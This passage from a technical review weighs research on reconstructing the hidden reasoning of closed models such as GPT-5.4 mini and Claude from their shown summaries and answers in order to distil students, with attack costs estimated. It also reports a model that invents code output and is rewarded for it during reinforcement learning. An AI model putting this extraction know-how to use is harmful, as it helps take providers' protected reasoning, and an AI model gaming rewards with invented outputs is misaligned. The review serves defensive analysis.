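Shen and colleagues intend this loss to teach the inverter which reasoning belongs to which response. But every pair compares a real trace with a synthetic one, never with another model's real trace. The inverter could therefore lower its loss considerably just by writing less like a model explaining an answer it has already been given.

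To isolate the effect of the DPO loss, they trained a second inverter by ordinary fine-tuning on the same real traces. With DPO, their judge model picked the reconstruction made from the matching response only 3 to 7 percentage points more often, so most of the ability to tell victims apart did not depend on DPO. Students benefited more from it. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, trained on up to 5,000 mathematics questions with DeepSeek's responses, where only the traces differ.

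| Traces added to DeepSeek's responses | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched student) | 27.2 | 15.0 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Trace inversion with R1 as the only surrogate | 28.5 | 17.0 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| Four surrogates, ordinary fine-tuning | 48.7 | 19.6 | 13.1 | 33.6 |
| Four surrogates, DPO | 57.9 | 33.2 | 19.2 | 50.3 |
| Synthetic traces from DeepSeek, by prompting | 45.9 | 24.8 | 15.7 | 47.3 |
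| DeepSeek's real traces | 49.3 | 23.0 | 16.7 | 56.9 |

Moving from one surrogate (R1) to four added 20 points on GSM8K but under 3 on MATH-500, while moving from ordinary fine-tuning to DPO added 9 points on GSM8K and 14 on MATH-500. On harder mathematics, the training loss seems to have mattered more than the surrogates. The 20-point gain is poor evidence that variety helps, because the four surrogates are also newer than R1, answered different questions and include at least one model from the victim's family. Shen and colleagues did not train an inverter on just one of the four, so their results can't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of newer models.

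GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, raises the same doubt about answer format as OpenBookQA. Its questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25%, and every student in the table scored below that.

MiMo, an open model family that Shen and colleagues kept out of the inverter's training, is a better test of transfer. The student scored 49.6% on GSM8K and 22.6% on MATH-500 when trained on traces reconstructed from MiMo's responses, compared with 54.0% and 18.6% when trained on MiMo's real traces. An inverter trained on four other families therefore produced traces about as useful as the real ones, at least in single runs with a small student.

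The closed victim was GPT-5.6-Luna. Training on its final responses alone raised the student from 27.2% to 42.8% on GSM8K and from 15.0% to 23.4% on MATH-500. Adding reconstructed traces raised the scores by another 8.93 and 6.40 points, to 51.8% and 29.8%. More than half of the total gain therefore did not require an inverter. The same student scored higher using DeepSeek's responses, reaching 57.9% and 33.2%. As with GPT-5.4 mini and R1, the attacker could have done at least as well with an open model.

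None of these results bears on weak surrogates, since all four were large, recent reasoning models.

### A reproduction in which trace inversion barely worked

The trace inversion row in that table comes from Shen and colleagues' reproduction of Zhang and colleagues' method without summaries. They trained Qwen3-4B on R1's traces from OpenThoughts. With DeepSeek's responses, the student gained only 1.3 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH-500. With Kimi's, it scored 38.1% on GSM8K and 16.4% on MATH-500. With GLM's, it scored 33.4% and 13.4%, and the MATH-500 score was below the untouched student's. Since R1 was the surrogate, a weak surrogate can't explain these results.

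Several things differed from the original experiment:

- The student was a 1.5-billion-parameter base model, whereas Zhang and colleagues used 7- and 8-billion-parameter models with instruction training.
- The inverter had 4 billion parameters instead of 7 billion.
- The student's questions came from OpenR1-Math-220k, a different collection from the one that supplied the inverter's training data. The original drew both from OpenThoughts.
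- The student saw at most 5,000 examples, half as many as in the original.
- Shen and colleagues were testing a competing method, and researchers rarely tune a baseline as carefully as their own work.

The same student learned far more from DeepSeek's real traces and from traces that DeepSeek was prompted to write, so the student's size can't be the whole explanation, and this inverter's traces must have been flawed. The change of question collection is a plausible cause, since prompt inverters also lost most of their accuracy when the subject matter changed. The comparison also favours the new method because DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM were all among its surrogates. Shen and colleagues report no trace-inversion student for MiMo, the only family that neither inverter had seen.

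Yu and colleagues did get good results from trace inversion with the original 7- and 8-billion-parameter students. Zhang and colleagues' own results without summaries were also weaker, but with R1 as both surrogate and victim, Qwen still improved by 2.9 points on MATH500 and 4.9 on JEEBench. The reproduction suggests that the attack may need adjustment to work in a new setting.

### Whether knowing the answer spoils a trace

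Lee and colleagues found that a student trained on solutions written to reach a known answer scored 16.2 points lower on MATH-500, averaged over three runs, than one trained on solutions written without the answer. The same problem could affect trace inversion, because every inverter is given the final answer first.

The loss grew with difficulty, from zero on the easiest level of MATH-500 to about 20 points on the two hardest levels and 27.2 points on the AIME competitions, where the score fell from 71.7% to 44.4%. The solutions written towards an answer were shorter, but that didn't cause the loss. When Lee and colleagues cut the other solutions to the same length, the student still scored 95.0% on MATH-500.

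The harmful solutions tended to state the answer early. Of the solutions written towards a known answer, 47.4% stated it in the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 26.6% of those written without it. Lee and colleagues trained one student on only the early-answer solutions and another on the rest. The first scored 64.2% and the second 86.2%. When they deleted the line that first stated the answer from each early-answer solution, typically 1.4% of the text, and trained again, the score rose to 88.8%.

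Most of the loss came from the instruction to argue towards the answer, which a trained inverter never receives. When the prompt asked the model to derive the result from scratch and reveal it only at the end, the loss shrank to 4.3 points. Lee and colleagues tested only prompted models, so their result is weaker evidence against trace inversion than it first appears.

In an ideal case, the harm would disappear entirely. Let *p*<sub>S</sub> again stand for the surrogate's probabilities, and suppose that a perfect inverter receives each answer *a* as often as the surrogate would give it. The average over all answers is then

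Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *p*<sub>S</sub>(*a* | *q*) × *p*<sub>S</sub>(*t* | *q*, *a*) = *p*<sub>S</sub>(*t* | *q*)

The right-hand side describes how the surrogate ordinarily works on the question, so the inverter would state answers early no more often than the surrogate does.

Real attacks differ from this ideal in two ways. First, the victim supplies the answers, and it solves problems that a weak surrogate almost never solves. Second, the surrogate had to work out its answers, whereas the inverter can copy the answer from its input, so the steps it writes before the answer need not lead to it. Both problems get worse as questions get harder for the surrogate, and in Lee and colleagues' experiments the losses were also largest on hard questions. The harm is therefore probably small with a strong surrogate and larger with a weak one, but nobody has measured it for a trained inverter.

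Shen and colleagues' synthetic traces most resemble Lee and colleagues' harmful solutions, because both come from prompts that ask for reasoning towards a known answer. When DeepSeek wrote these traces for Kimi's responses, the student trained on them scored 50.6% on GSM8K and 26.6% on MATH-500, compared with 56.9% and 27.2% when trained on Kimi's real traces. For GLM's responses, the differences were 1 point or less. The harm seems milder in a student that starts with low scores, which agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that models with room to improve can still gain from such solutions. DPO uses these synthetic traces as its bad examples, so it may succeed partly because it steers the inverter away from them.

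### Whether the inverter removes dead ends

Zhang and colleagues interpret the effect of the answer in the opposite way. They argue that R1's real traces contain backtracking and abandoned approaches, which are noise for a student, and that an inverter given the answer writes cleaner reasoning. They cite cases where R1 was both surrogate and victim, and some students trained on reconstructed traces outscored those trained on real traces. Without summaries, Qwen scored 74.1% against 72.2% on MATH500, and Llama scored 62.0% against 59.6% on MATH500 and 25.2% against 23.8% on JEEBench.

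These differences are between 1.4 and 2.4 points, so they could be due to chance. In the largest difference in the same experiment, Qwen did better with real traces, scoring 43.7% on JEEBench compared with 33.2% with reconstructed ones. The traces' length is also evidence against the explanation. R1's real traces averaged 6,131 tokens and the reconstructed ones 6,021. An inverter that routinely left out dead ends would presumably write much shorter traces, unless it filled the space with something else. Zhang and colleagues show one example of cleaner reasoning but don't count abandoned approaches across the data.

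It is also doubtful that removing dead ends would help. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, conclude that a student needs to see how a model notices errors and recovers from them. They deleted random reasoning steps from training traces, and the more they deleted, the worse their student did. When only the final worked solution was left, the student scored 7 points lower than before training. However, random deletion also breaks the connections between the remaining steps, so carefully removing only the dead ends might do less damage.

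### Why weak traces can teach at all

The same study helps explain how traces full of mistakes could still be useful. Li, Cao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, and then on altered sets of traces. The scores are averages over four math tests.

| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (untouched student) | 56.7 |
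| Correct traces, unaltered | 66.3 |
| Traces that end in wrong answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed, with their sentences | 63.0 |
| Steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| Steps deleted, leaving the final solution | 49.5 |
| Steps replaced by steps from other problems | 44.5 |

Errors within steps lowered the student's score by only a few points, except that the average fell to 2.7% when every digit was wrong. Disrupting the order of the steps removed the whole benefit. The student apparently learned how one step should follow from another, and could ignore many individual mistakes. Li, Cao and colleagues also found that training on such traces improved students about as much as letting the untrained student try each problem 2 to 16 times and keeping the best attempt. This suggests that the traces mostly teach a student to use abilities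 it already has more reliably, and a weak surrogate might be able to teach that.

However, QwQ is a capable model, and its failed attempts are probably still coherent from step to step. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that fails on a hard problem may also reason incoherently, which gives the student poor structure as well as poor content. The Qwen student trained directly on R1-Weak's traces lost 8 points on MATH500, so tolerance for small errors didn't prevent the drop.

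*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports better results with weak models as direct teachers. The student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 60.2% on MATH500 before training. The teachers had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and scored 32.2% and 59.0%.

| Teacher | Student after training on all traces | Student after training on correct traces only |
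|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 52.0 | 69.2 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 71.2 | 79.0 |

Correct traces from a teacher no better than the student gave almost the same result as reinforcement learning on the student itself, which reached 80.2%. Filtering the weaker teacher's traces changed their effect from harmful to helpful. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a teacher's ability to write well-formed reasoning matters more than its size or accuracy, and that strengthening the teacher beyond a moderate level brings diminishing returns.

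These students needed only reference answers for the filtering, not a victim or an inverter. Zhang and colleagues don't report a student trained on just the correct traces from R1-Weak, which would be a stronger baseline than the unfiltered traces. Such a student might still fail, because theirs had already learned to write out its working, and because Yuan and colleagues limited traces to 4,096 tokens, while traces in R1's style often run longer. But without that baseline, we can't rule out that part of the inverter's advantage over the surrogate's traces comes from the victim's correct answers, and that filtering the surrogate's traces would have given the same benefit.

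### Students that are too small for a strong teacher

A stronger teacher isn't always better for a small student. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten models on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. Averaged over five tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 34.2% after training on short solutions and 27.0% after training on long reasoning traces. Long traces were slightly better for the 7-billion-parameter version (48.9% against 47.2%) and much better for the 32-billion-parameter version (73.0% against 59.3%).

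Teacher size followed the same pattern. A 0.5-billion-parameter student scored 3.5 points higher with a 3-billion-parameter teacher than with a 72-billion-parameter one, while a 7-billion-parameter student scored 6.6 points higher with the larger teacher. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still treats the smaller student's result as an exception to the rule that a stronger teacher is better.

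This effect may explain why students trained on Shen and colleagues' reconstructed traces beat students trained on the victims' real traces in 10 of 12 comparisons, which covered four families of victims on GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA. Their student was a 1.5-billion-parameter base model, and Li, Yue and colleagues found that small base models have more trouble learning from strong teachers than instruction-tuned models do. If a 4-billion-parameter inverter writes simpler reasoning than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, such a student could learn more from the inverter's traces even if they recovered none of the hidden reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' students are unlikely to benefit from a surrogate's weakness in this way, because they have 7 and 8 billion parameters, a range in which stronger teachers did better.

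## Whether reinforcement learning afterwards makes a crude reconstruction enough

The student scores so far were all measured right after distillation, but a capable attacker would probably keep training. Developers of reasoning models usually follow distillation with reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful attempts at checkable problems more likely. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's account of its own model, reports that reinforcement learning matched or beat heavy fine-tuning in every area tested. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, raising accuracy from 69.7% to 78.6% on the 2024 AIME competition and from 50.2% to 67.4% on the 2025 one.

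Poor traces might therefore leave a student with a low score but still able to learn a lot from reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues argue that earlier studies of distillation attacks, including Zhang and colleagues', can mislead because they test students before any reinforcement learning. In their own attack, a small model that wasn't trained for the task rebuilds the traces, so an attacker may not need a surrogate at all.

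### Problems a student can sometimes solve

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Suppose student A solves the first of two problems in 90% of attempts and never solves the second, while student B solves the first in 60% of attempts and the second in 10%. A's pass@1 is 45%, higher than B's 35%. With 16 attempts at each problem, A almost certainly solves the first but still never solves the second, so its pass@16 is 50%. B also almost certainly solves the first and has a chance of 1 − 0.9<sup>16</sup>, or 81%, of solving the second, so its pass@16 is 91%.

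To estimate pass@k for one problem, researchers sample *n* answers, count the number *c* that are correct, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the chance that *k* answers drawn from the sample are all wrong. Javaheri and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each question. A student that gets 3 of the 256 right has a pass@1 of 1.2% and a pass@128 of 88%.

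Reinforcement learning depends on these rare successes. The usual method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model make a group of attempts at each question, often 8 or 16, and gives each attempt a score *S*, here 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, give the quantity that decides how strongly training encourages or discourages an attempt:

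advantage = (*S* − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If one attempt in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and that of each wrong attempt is −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. A student that solves a problem 1% of the time produces at least one correct attempt in only 8% of groups of eight, compared with 57% for a student that solves it 10% of the time. A crude trace that raises the student's chance from 1% to 10% barely improves its test score, but it lets the student learn from about seven times as many groups during reinforcement learning.

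### Why distillation broadens a student and practice sharpens it

Javaheri and colleagues explain the different effects of the two kinds of training by what each one penalises. With *x* standing for a possible solution, distillation on average minimises

Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *p*<sub>victim</sub>(*x*) × log( *p*<sub>victim</sub>(*x*) ÷ *p*<sub>student</sub>(*x*) )

Reinforcement learning, in a version that also rewards varied answers, minimises the same expression with the roles reversed and an ideal teacher, which strongly favours correct solutions, in place of the victim:

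Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *p*<sub>student</sub>(*x*) × log( *p*<sub>student</sub>(*x*) ÷ *p*<sub>ideal</sub>(*x*) )

Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, A and B. Both teachers write each one half the time, while the student writes A 99% of the time and B 1%. The first sum is then 1.61 and the second is 0.64. As the student's probability of writing B falls to zero, the first sum grows without limit, but the second rises only to 0.69. Distillation therefore pushes the student to keep some probability on everything the victim writes, even if it makes more mistakes. Reinforcement learning lets the student settle on whatever already works. Javaheri and colleagues call this a speculative explanation for the pass@k results.

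In some experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 more than distillation did, while distillation raised pass@k more when k was large. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that a model distilled from R1 had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k, and concluded that reinforcement learning stays within what the base model can already do. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) attributes the wider range of problems that distilled models can solve to new knowledge rather than new reasoning patterns. If that is right, a weak surrogate can't supply the most valuable part of a trace, which is the stronger model's knowledge.

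Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning alone can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Liu and colleagues found that it improved their 7-billion-parameter model's pass@k up to k = 128, although on the 2025 AIME problems the gain shrank from 8.3 points at k = 8 to 1.2 at k = 128. On a recent set of LiveCodeBench problems, the gain was still 5 points at k = 128. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that giving models a teacher's guidance on problems at the edge of their ability before reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@256. A teacher's help beforehand can therefore still be useful, even if reinforcement learning alone can extend a model's range.

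### Distillation, reinforcement learning, and both

Javaheri and colleagues trained eight open base models by distillation and by reinforcement learning on the same questions. The smallest student had a smaller teacher than the other seven, which learned from Qwen2.5-14B after it had been trained with reinforcement learning. They ran both methods in sequence only on students with up to 3 billion parameters because they lacked the computing power for larger ones. The table shows average accuracy on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva Math, another set of competition problems.

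| Student | Untouched | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0 | 80.1 | 82.2 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 | 36.6 | 64.7 | – |
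| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2 | 84.7 | 79.3 | – |

Reinforcement learning beat distillation for every student except Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That model tends to write Python code and then invent the code's output. Distillation removed this habit, but reinforcement learning strengthened it because the invented output was often right.

Distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave the best score for all five students trained with both. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, it added more than 6 points for Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 2B, but only 0.5 to 1.3 points for the Qwen students. When Javaheri and colleagues repeated this training on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen student under nearly the same conditions, as part of their test of a defence, the gain was 0.3 points.

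Independent results also show that a model's score straight after distillation is a poor guide to its score after reinforcement learning. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models by distillation followed by reinforcement learning. In one set of Llama students, the first score explained 43% of the variation in the second. Students trained on short examples scored better after distillation but worse after reinforcement learning. Among Llama students trained on different examples, pass@64 after distillation had a rank correlation of 0.94 with final performance, against 0.69 for pass@1. Someone comparing reconstruction methods by pass@1 alone could easily choose the wrong one.

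Liu and colleagues found that the gap between two of their student models on the 2024 AIME problems narrowed from 6.6 points to 1.6 after reinforcement learning, with the stronger student still ahead.

### An untrained model expands the summaries

For the reconstruction experiment, Javaheri and colleagues first attacked an open victim, the same Qwen2.5-14B model trained with reinforcement learning. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct summarise the victim's worked solutions, keeping the main results and leaving out full derivations. A second small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then expanded each summary into a full solution. This *expander* takes the place of the trained inverter in Zhang and colleagues' attack, but Javaheri and colleagues only prompted it to write out the working. The student was Llama-3.2-3B, the base version of the expander.

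One problem asks for the remainder when (*x*⁴ − 1)(*x*² − 1) is divided by 1 + *x* + *x*². The victim substitutes ω, a complex cube root of 1 that makes the divisor zero. The summary includes this substitution, the resulting product (ω − 1)(−2 − ω), the identity ω² + ω = −1 that reduces it to 3, and the remaining steps to the answer, which is also 3. The expander only has to fill in the algebra between these results. This is much easier than expanding GPT-5.4 mini's summary of the vector exercise, which contained no numbers.

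| What the Llama-3.2-3B student received | GSM8K | Minerva | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untouched) | 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 40.7 | 17.3 | 14.8 |
| Real traces | 33.4 | 13.7 | 12.4 |
| Expanded summaries | 24.0 | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| Real traces, then reinforcement learning | 48.7 | 23.6 | 19.4 |
| Expanded summaries, then reinforcement learning | 36.7 | 22.5 | 21.0 |

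Before reinforcement learning, the student trained on expanded summaries did clearly worse than the student trained on real traces on all three tests. Afterwards, it was 1.1 points behind on Minerva and 1.6 points ahead on MATH500, the two harder tests. Both students beat reinforcement learning alone by 4.6 to 6.3 points on these tests. At scores near 20%, the standard error on MATH500 is about 1.8 points, so the result supports only rough equality. The two tests are also probably not independent, since Javaheri and colleagues cite the MATH collection as the source of Minerva Math, and MATH500 is a sample from that collection.

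The attack failed on GSM8K. The student trained on expanded summaries finished 12 points below the one trained on real traces and 4 points below the one that had only practised. Javaheri and colleagues reasonably concentrate on the harder tests, because attackers want help with difficult problems, but the student's gains on those tests came with worse school arithmetic. They suggest that this happened because the training questions included too few easy ones.

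A second round of distillation and reinforcement learning, on harder questions, made up the loss. The GSM8K score rose to 49.0% with expanded summaries, against 48.4% with real traces. On the harder tests, however, the student trained on real traces pulled ahead, scoring 26.1% against 23.5% on Minerva and 22.4% against 20.6% on MATH500. The crude reconstruction may therefore fall behind as training continues. The second round didn't include a student trained with reinforcement learning alone, so it doesn't show how much the traces still contributed.

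Two further experiments tested where the gain came from. In one, the expander solved the questions without the victim's summaries, and the student trained on its solutions. After reinforcement learning, this student did no better on hard problems than one trained by reinforcement learning alone. The gain therefore depended on the victim's information rather than on having a second model as a teacher. The control is incomplete, because an expander working alone also gets more answers wrong, so correct public solutions might have worked as well as the victim's summaries. Zhang and colleagues did not run a control of this kind.

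In the other experiment, the student trained directly on the summaries. Its score improved after distillation, but the improvement disappeared after reinforcement learning. Expanding the summaries therefore mattered, even though a 3-billion-parameter model did it.

### Claude, GPT-5 mini and Gemini

Javaheri and colleagues then attacked three closed models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, using the summaries and answers that the services show. Claude's summaries are the shortest, GPT-5 mini's are the longest, and Gemini's are chatty and full of checks. The expander first rewrote each summary and answer as a uniform list of steps, then expanded the list.

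For Claude and GPT-5 mini, they also had the hidden traces, which they obtained through a separate attack and disclosed to the providers. More than 99% of these traces matched the length the provider reported. The students trained on them provide a baseline for training on real traces from a closed victim model, which Zhang and colleagues did not have.

| What the student trained on before reinforcement learning | GSM8K | Minerva | MATH500 | Average |
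|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.7 | 17.3 | 14.8 | 24.3 |
| GPT-5 mini's real traces | 47.2 | 21.9 | 17.2 | 28.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6's real traces | 45.8 | 22.8 | 18.6 | 29.1 |
| The open Qwen victim's real traces | 48.7 | 23.6 | 19.4 | 30.5 |

Javaheri and colleagues report that, after reinforcement learning, students trained on expanded summaries from Claude and GPT-5 mini performed about as well as those trained on the models' real traces. On GSM8K, Claude's expanded summaries did better than its real traces, while those from GPT-5 mini and Gemini did slightly worse than the alternative. Gemini's summaries couldn't be compared with its real traces because Google had already blocked the separate attack needed to get them, so the claim that its summaries leak as much is inferred from the other victim models.

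Matching the real traces is a modest result, because the real traces added only 4 to 5 points over practice alone. About half of that gain depended on a marker that makes the student begin its response with reasoning. When Javaheri and colleagues left the marker out, the averages fell to 26.8% for GPT-5 mini and 26.3% for Claude. The hidden reasoning of both closed models also produced slightly worse students than the open 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did. As in the experiments with R1, an attacker could have done at least as well without targeting a closed model.

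### What reinforcement learning would have achieved alone

For an attacker who can run reinforcement learning, the right baseline is a student trained that way without the victim model's outputs. Averaged over Minerva and MATH500, the Llama student scored 2.9% before any of this training, 16.1% after reinforcement learning alone, and 21.8% after training on expanded summaries followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone therefore accounts for about 70% of the improvement, or about 90% when GSM8K is included.

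These shares depend on a doubtful starting score. The untouched Llama student's 0.8% on GSM8K probably reflects the format of its answers. Another table in the paper gives the same model 21.1% on GSM8K and an average of 12.1%, apparently because of a different prompt. Starting from those scores, practice alone accounts for about 60% of the improvement on the harder tests and 84% on all three.

Zhang and colleagues' results also look worse when compared with reinforcement learning alone. With R1-Weak as the surrogate and GPT-5.4 mini as the victim, their Qwen student scored 73.2% on MATH500. Javaheri and colleagues used only reinforcement learning to raise Qwen2.5-7B from 64.2% to 78.8%. For Llama, Zhang and colleagues' best result with R1-Weak was 50.2%, while reinforcement learning took Llama-3.1-8B from 13.4% to 59.0%. Zhang and colleagues used the instruction-tuned versions of these models,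 and the two groups' tests may differ, but the higher scores required no victim or surrogate. Reinforcement learning needs problems with known answers, so this alternative isn't available for every task.

Training on the weak surrogate's traces could still prepare a student for reinforcement learning. A student that gained only 2 points from distillation might have a much higher pass@k, and so benefit more from reinforcement learning than the original model would. This seems unlikely to help Qwen students. Javaheri and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models reached the same level after reinforcement learning whether they had first trained on real traces, expanded summaries or nothing. They suspect that these models improve in reinforcement learning even when the rewards are meaningless. Kang and colleagues likewise found that Qwen3-4B students performed similarly after reinforcement learning,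 regardless of how they had been distilled.

### Whether the attacker still needs a surrogate

These results suggest that an attacker does not need surrogate traces when a provider shows detailed summaries. If an untrained 3-billion-parameter model writes good enough expansions, collecting a surrogate's traces and training an inverter on them may add little. But neither group has compared the two methods. Javaheri and colleagues did not test a trained inverter, and Zhang and colleagues did not apply reinforcement learning afterwards.

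The evidence for the untrained expander also comes from a single student. Javaheri and colleagues tried Gemma 2B and Falcon3-3B as alternatives, but both models and their expanders did very badly before reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that the attack needs some minimum ability. All the tasks were mathematical, and no student in the reconstruction experiments had more than 3 billion parameters. Real attackers would use far larger models and probably want other skills, such as long programming tasks. Javaheri and colleagues expect the attack to carry over because summaries leak information at every scale.

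The traces' short length is a more specific reason for doubt. Claude's hidden traces for these questions had a median length of 175 tokens, while R1's traces in Zhang and colleagues' experiments averaged about 6,000. One of Javaheri and colleagues' problems is to count the orders in which someone can eat three apples, two oranges and two bananas. Claude's summary gives the whole calculation, 7! ÷ (3! × 2! × 2!) = 210, so a weak expander can supply the little reasoning that is missing. When a hard problem takes thousands of tokens of false starts, the summary necessarily omits more, which leaves the expander much more to reconstruct.

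The tests also allowed at most 2,048 tokens per answer, which would lower the score of a student that had learned to reason at length. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, Qwen2.5-7B's average fell from 70.0% before training to 54.4%. Javaheri and colleagues don't explain the drop, but truncated answers are a likely cause. Their finding that real traces help no more than crude ones may therefore not hold where long reasoning improves answers.

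A surrogate seems most likely to matter when the provider shows only answers. The expander gave no lasting benefit without summaries, although Javaheri and colleagues didn't test it with the victim's answers alone. Zhang and colleagues' inverter, trained on R1-Weak, also did poorly without summaries, but its students had no reinforcement learning afterwards. A useful experiment would train one student on the inverter's traces and another on an untrained expander's, both produced from the same answers, and then give the same reinforcement learning to both and to a student trained on neither. Measuring pass@64 before that stage would be a first check that takes less compute. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* similarly recommends judging defences by what a distilled student can solve in several attempts.

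## What the attack costs

Zhang and colleagues report that collecting GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries for 10,000 questions costs $173.28 at OpenAI's prices, or about 1.7 cents a question. OpenAI charges $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, so 1.7 cents pays for roughly 3,850 output tokens. A typical hidden trace accounts for around 2,400 of them, so the attacker probably spends most of the money on reasoning that OpenAI bills for but doesn't show. The total is too small to deter an attacker, but it covers only one step of a small experiment with a cheap victim model.

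### Larger budgets and more expensive victims

The same price per question gives these totals for larger attacks:

| Queries | What the number corresponds to | Cost at 1.7 cents each |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Zhang and colleagues' main experiment | $173 |
| 114,000 | the OpenThoughts collection | $2,000 |
| 1.2 million | OpenThoughts3, a larger successor | $21,000 |
| 16 million | the campaigns Anthropic reported in February 2026 | $277,000 |

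The strongest models cost much more to query. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) cites a price of $50 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Claude Fable, 11 times the price of GPT-5.4 mini. At that price, 1.2 million queries would cost about $231,000 if Fable's answers were as long as GPT-5.4 mini's. The cost would probably be higher, because an attacker would send Fable harder questions, which need longer answers.

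Agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools such as a code editor, are expensive for another reason. At each step, the model usually rereads the whole session so far. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-5.4 mini takes 50 steps, reading an average of 40,000 tokens and writing 1,000 at each. The session uses 2 million input tokens, for $1.50, and 50,000 output tokens, for about $0.23. The total of about $1.73, before any discount for repeated input, is 100 times the cost of one question in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

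### What more queries bought

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of queries to the victim, with R1 as the surrogate and Qwen as the student.

| Victim queries | Cost | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched student) | $0 | 71.2 | 28.3 |
| 5,000 | $87 | 67.0 | 38.8 |
| 10,000 | $173 | 77.6 | 43.7 |
| 15,000 | $260 | 80.8 | 44.5 |

The first 5,000 queries made the student worse at competition mathematics than it had been before training. The next 5,000 added more than 10 points on MATH500 and about 5 on JEEBench, and the last 5,000 added 3.2 and 0.8 points, respectively. LiveCodeBench scores declined slightly as the number of queries grew. The score of 77.6 is uncertain because the main results in the May version give 76.0. The 77.6 matches the result in the March version, when the victim was GPT-5 mini.

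These runs all used the strong surrogate. Zhang and colleagues report results with R1-Weak only for 10,000 queries, so they don't show whether a larger budget could make up for a weak surrogate. They suggest that more queries improve the inverter's traces by exposing it to more varied reasoning. But in their method, the inverter finishes training before it receives any of the victim's output. A simpler explanation is that the student improved because it saw more examples. In that case, an attacker with a weak surrogate who paid for more queries would get more traces with the same flaws.

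### Costs beyond the queries

The $173.28 covers only the victim's output. The other costs of an experiment this size are as follows, with rough estimates where the published figures allow them:

- **Generating traces.** The surrogate writes 10,000 traces for the inverter's training, and the inverter then writes 10,000 for the student's. At about 5,000 tokens each, that makes 100 million tokens. They would cost $450 at GPT-5.4 mini's output price, and models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters should be much cheaper to run.
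- **Training.** A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. A 7-billion-parameter model that goes three times through 10,000 examples of 6,000 tokens therefore needs about 7.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations. An A100, the Nvidia chip that Zhang and colleagues used, would take about 21 hours at a third of its top speed, and their eight chips together would take under three. Training both the inverter and the student would cost about $84 if a chip rents for $2 an hour.
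- **Failed runs.** Each additional student costs about $42 on the same assumptions. An attacker should expect several, since small changes in the training data can ruin a student.
- **Checking the data.** Having GPT-5.4 mini read all 10,000 reconstructed traces would cost about $38 for the input. If it reasoned about each trace for as long as it did about the original questions, the output would add about another $110.
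- **Reinforcement learning.** Eight attempts of 3,000 tokens at each of 10,000 questions come to 240 million tokens in a single pass. That is more than the 180 million tokens the student processes during distillation, and the student has to write these attempts as well as learn from them.
- **Access.** An attacker in a country that the provider doesn't serve has to go through an intermediary. Anthropic's February post describes services that resell access to Claude but gives no prices.

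Even with the high estimate for generating traces, one attempt without reinforcement learning would cost less than $1,000. A more realistic student, with 70 billion parameters and 1.2 million examples, would need 1,200 times as much training compute, or about 25,000 chip-hours. That would cost about $50,000, more than the queries to GPT-5.4 mini but less than the same number of queries to Fable.

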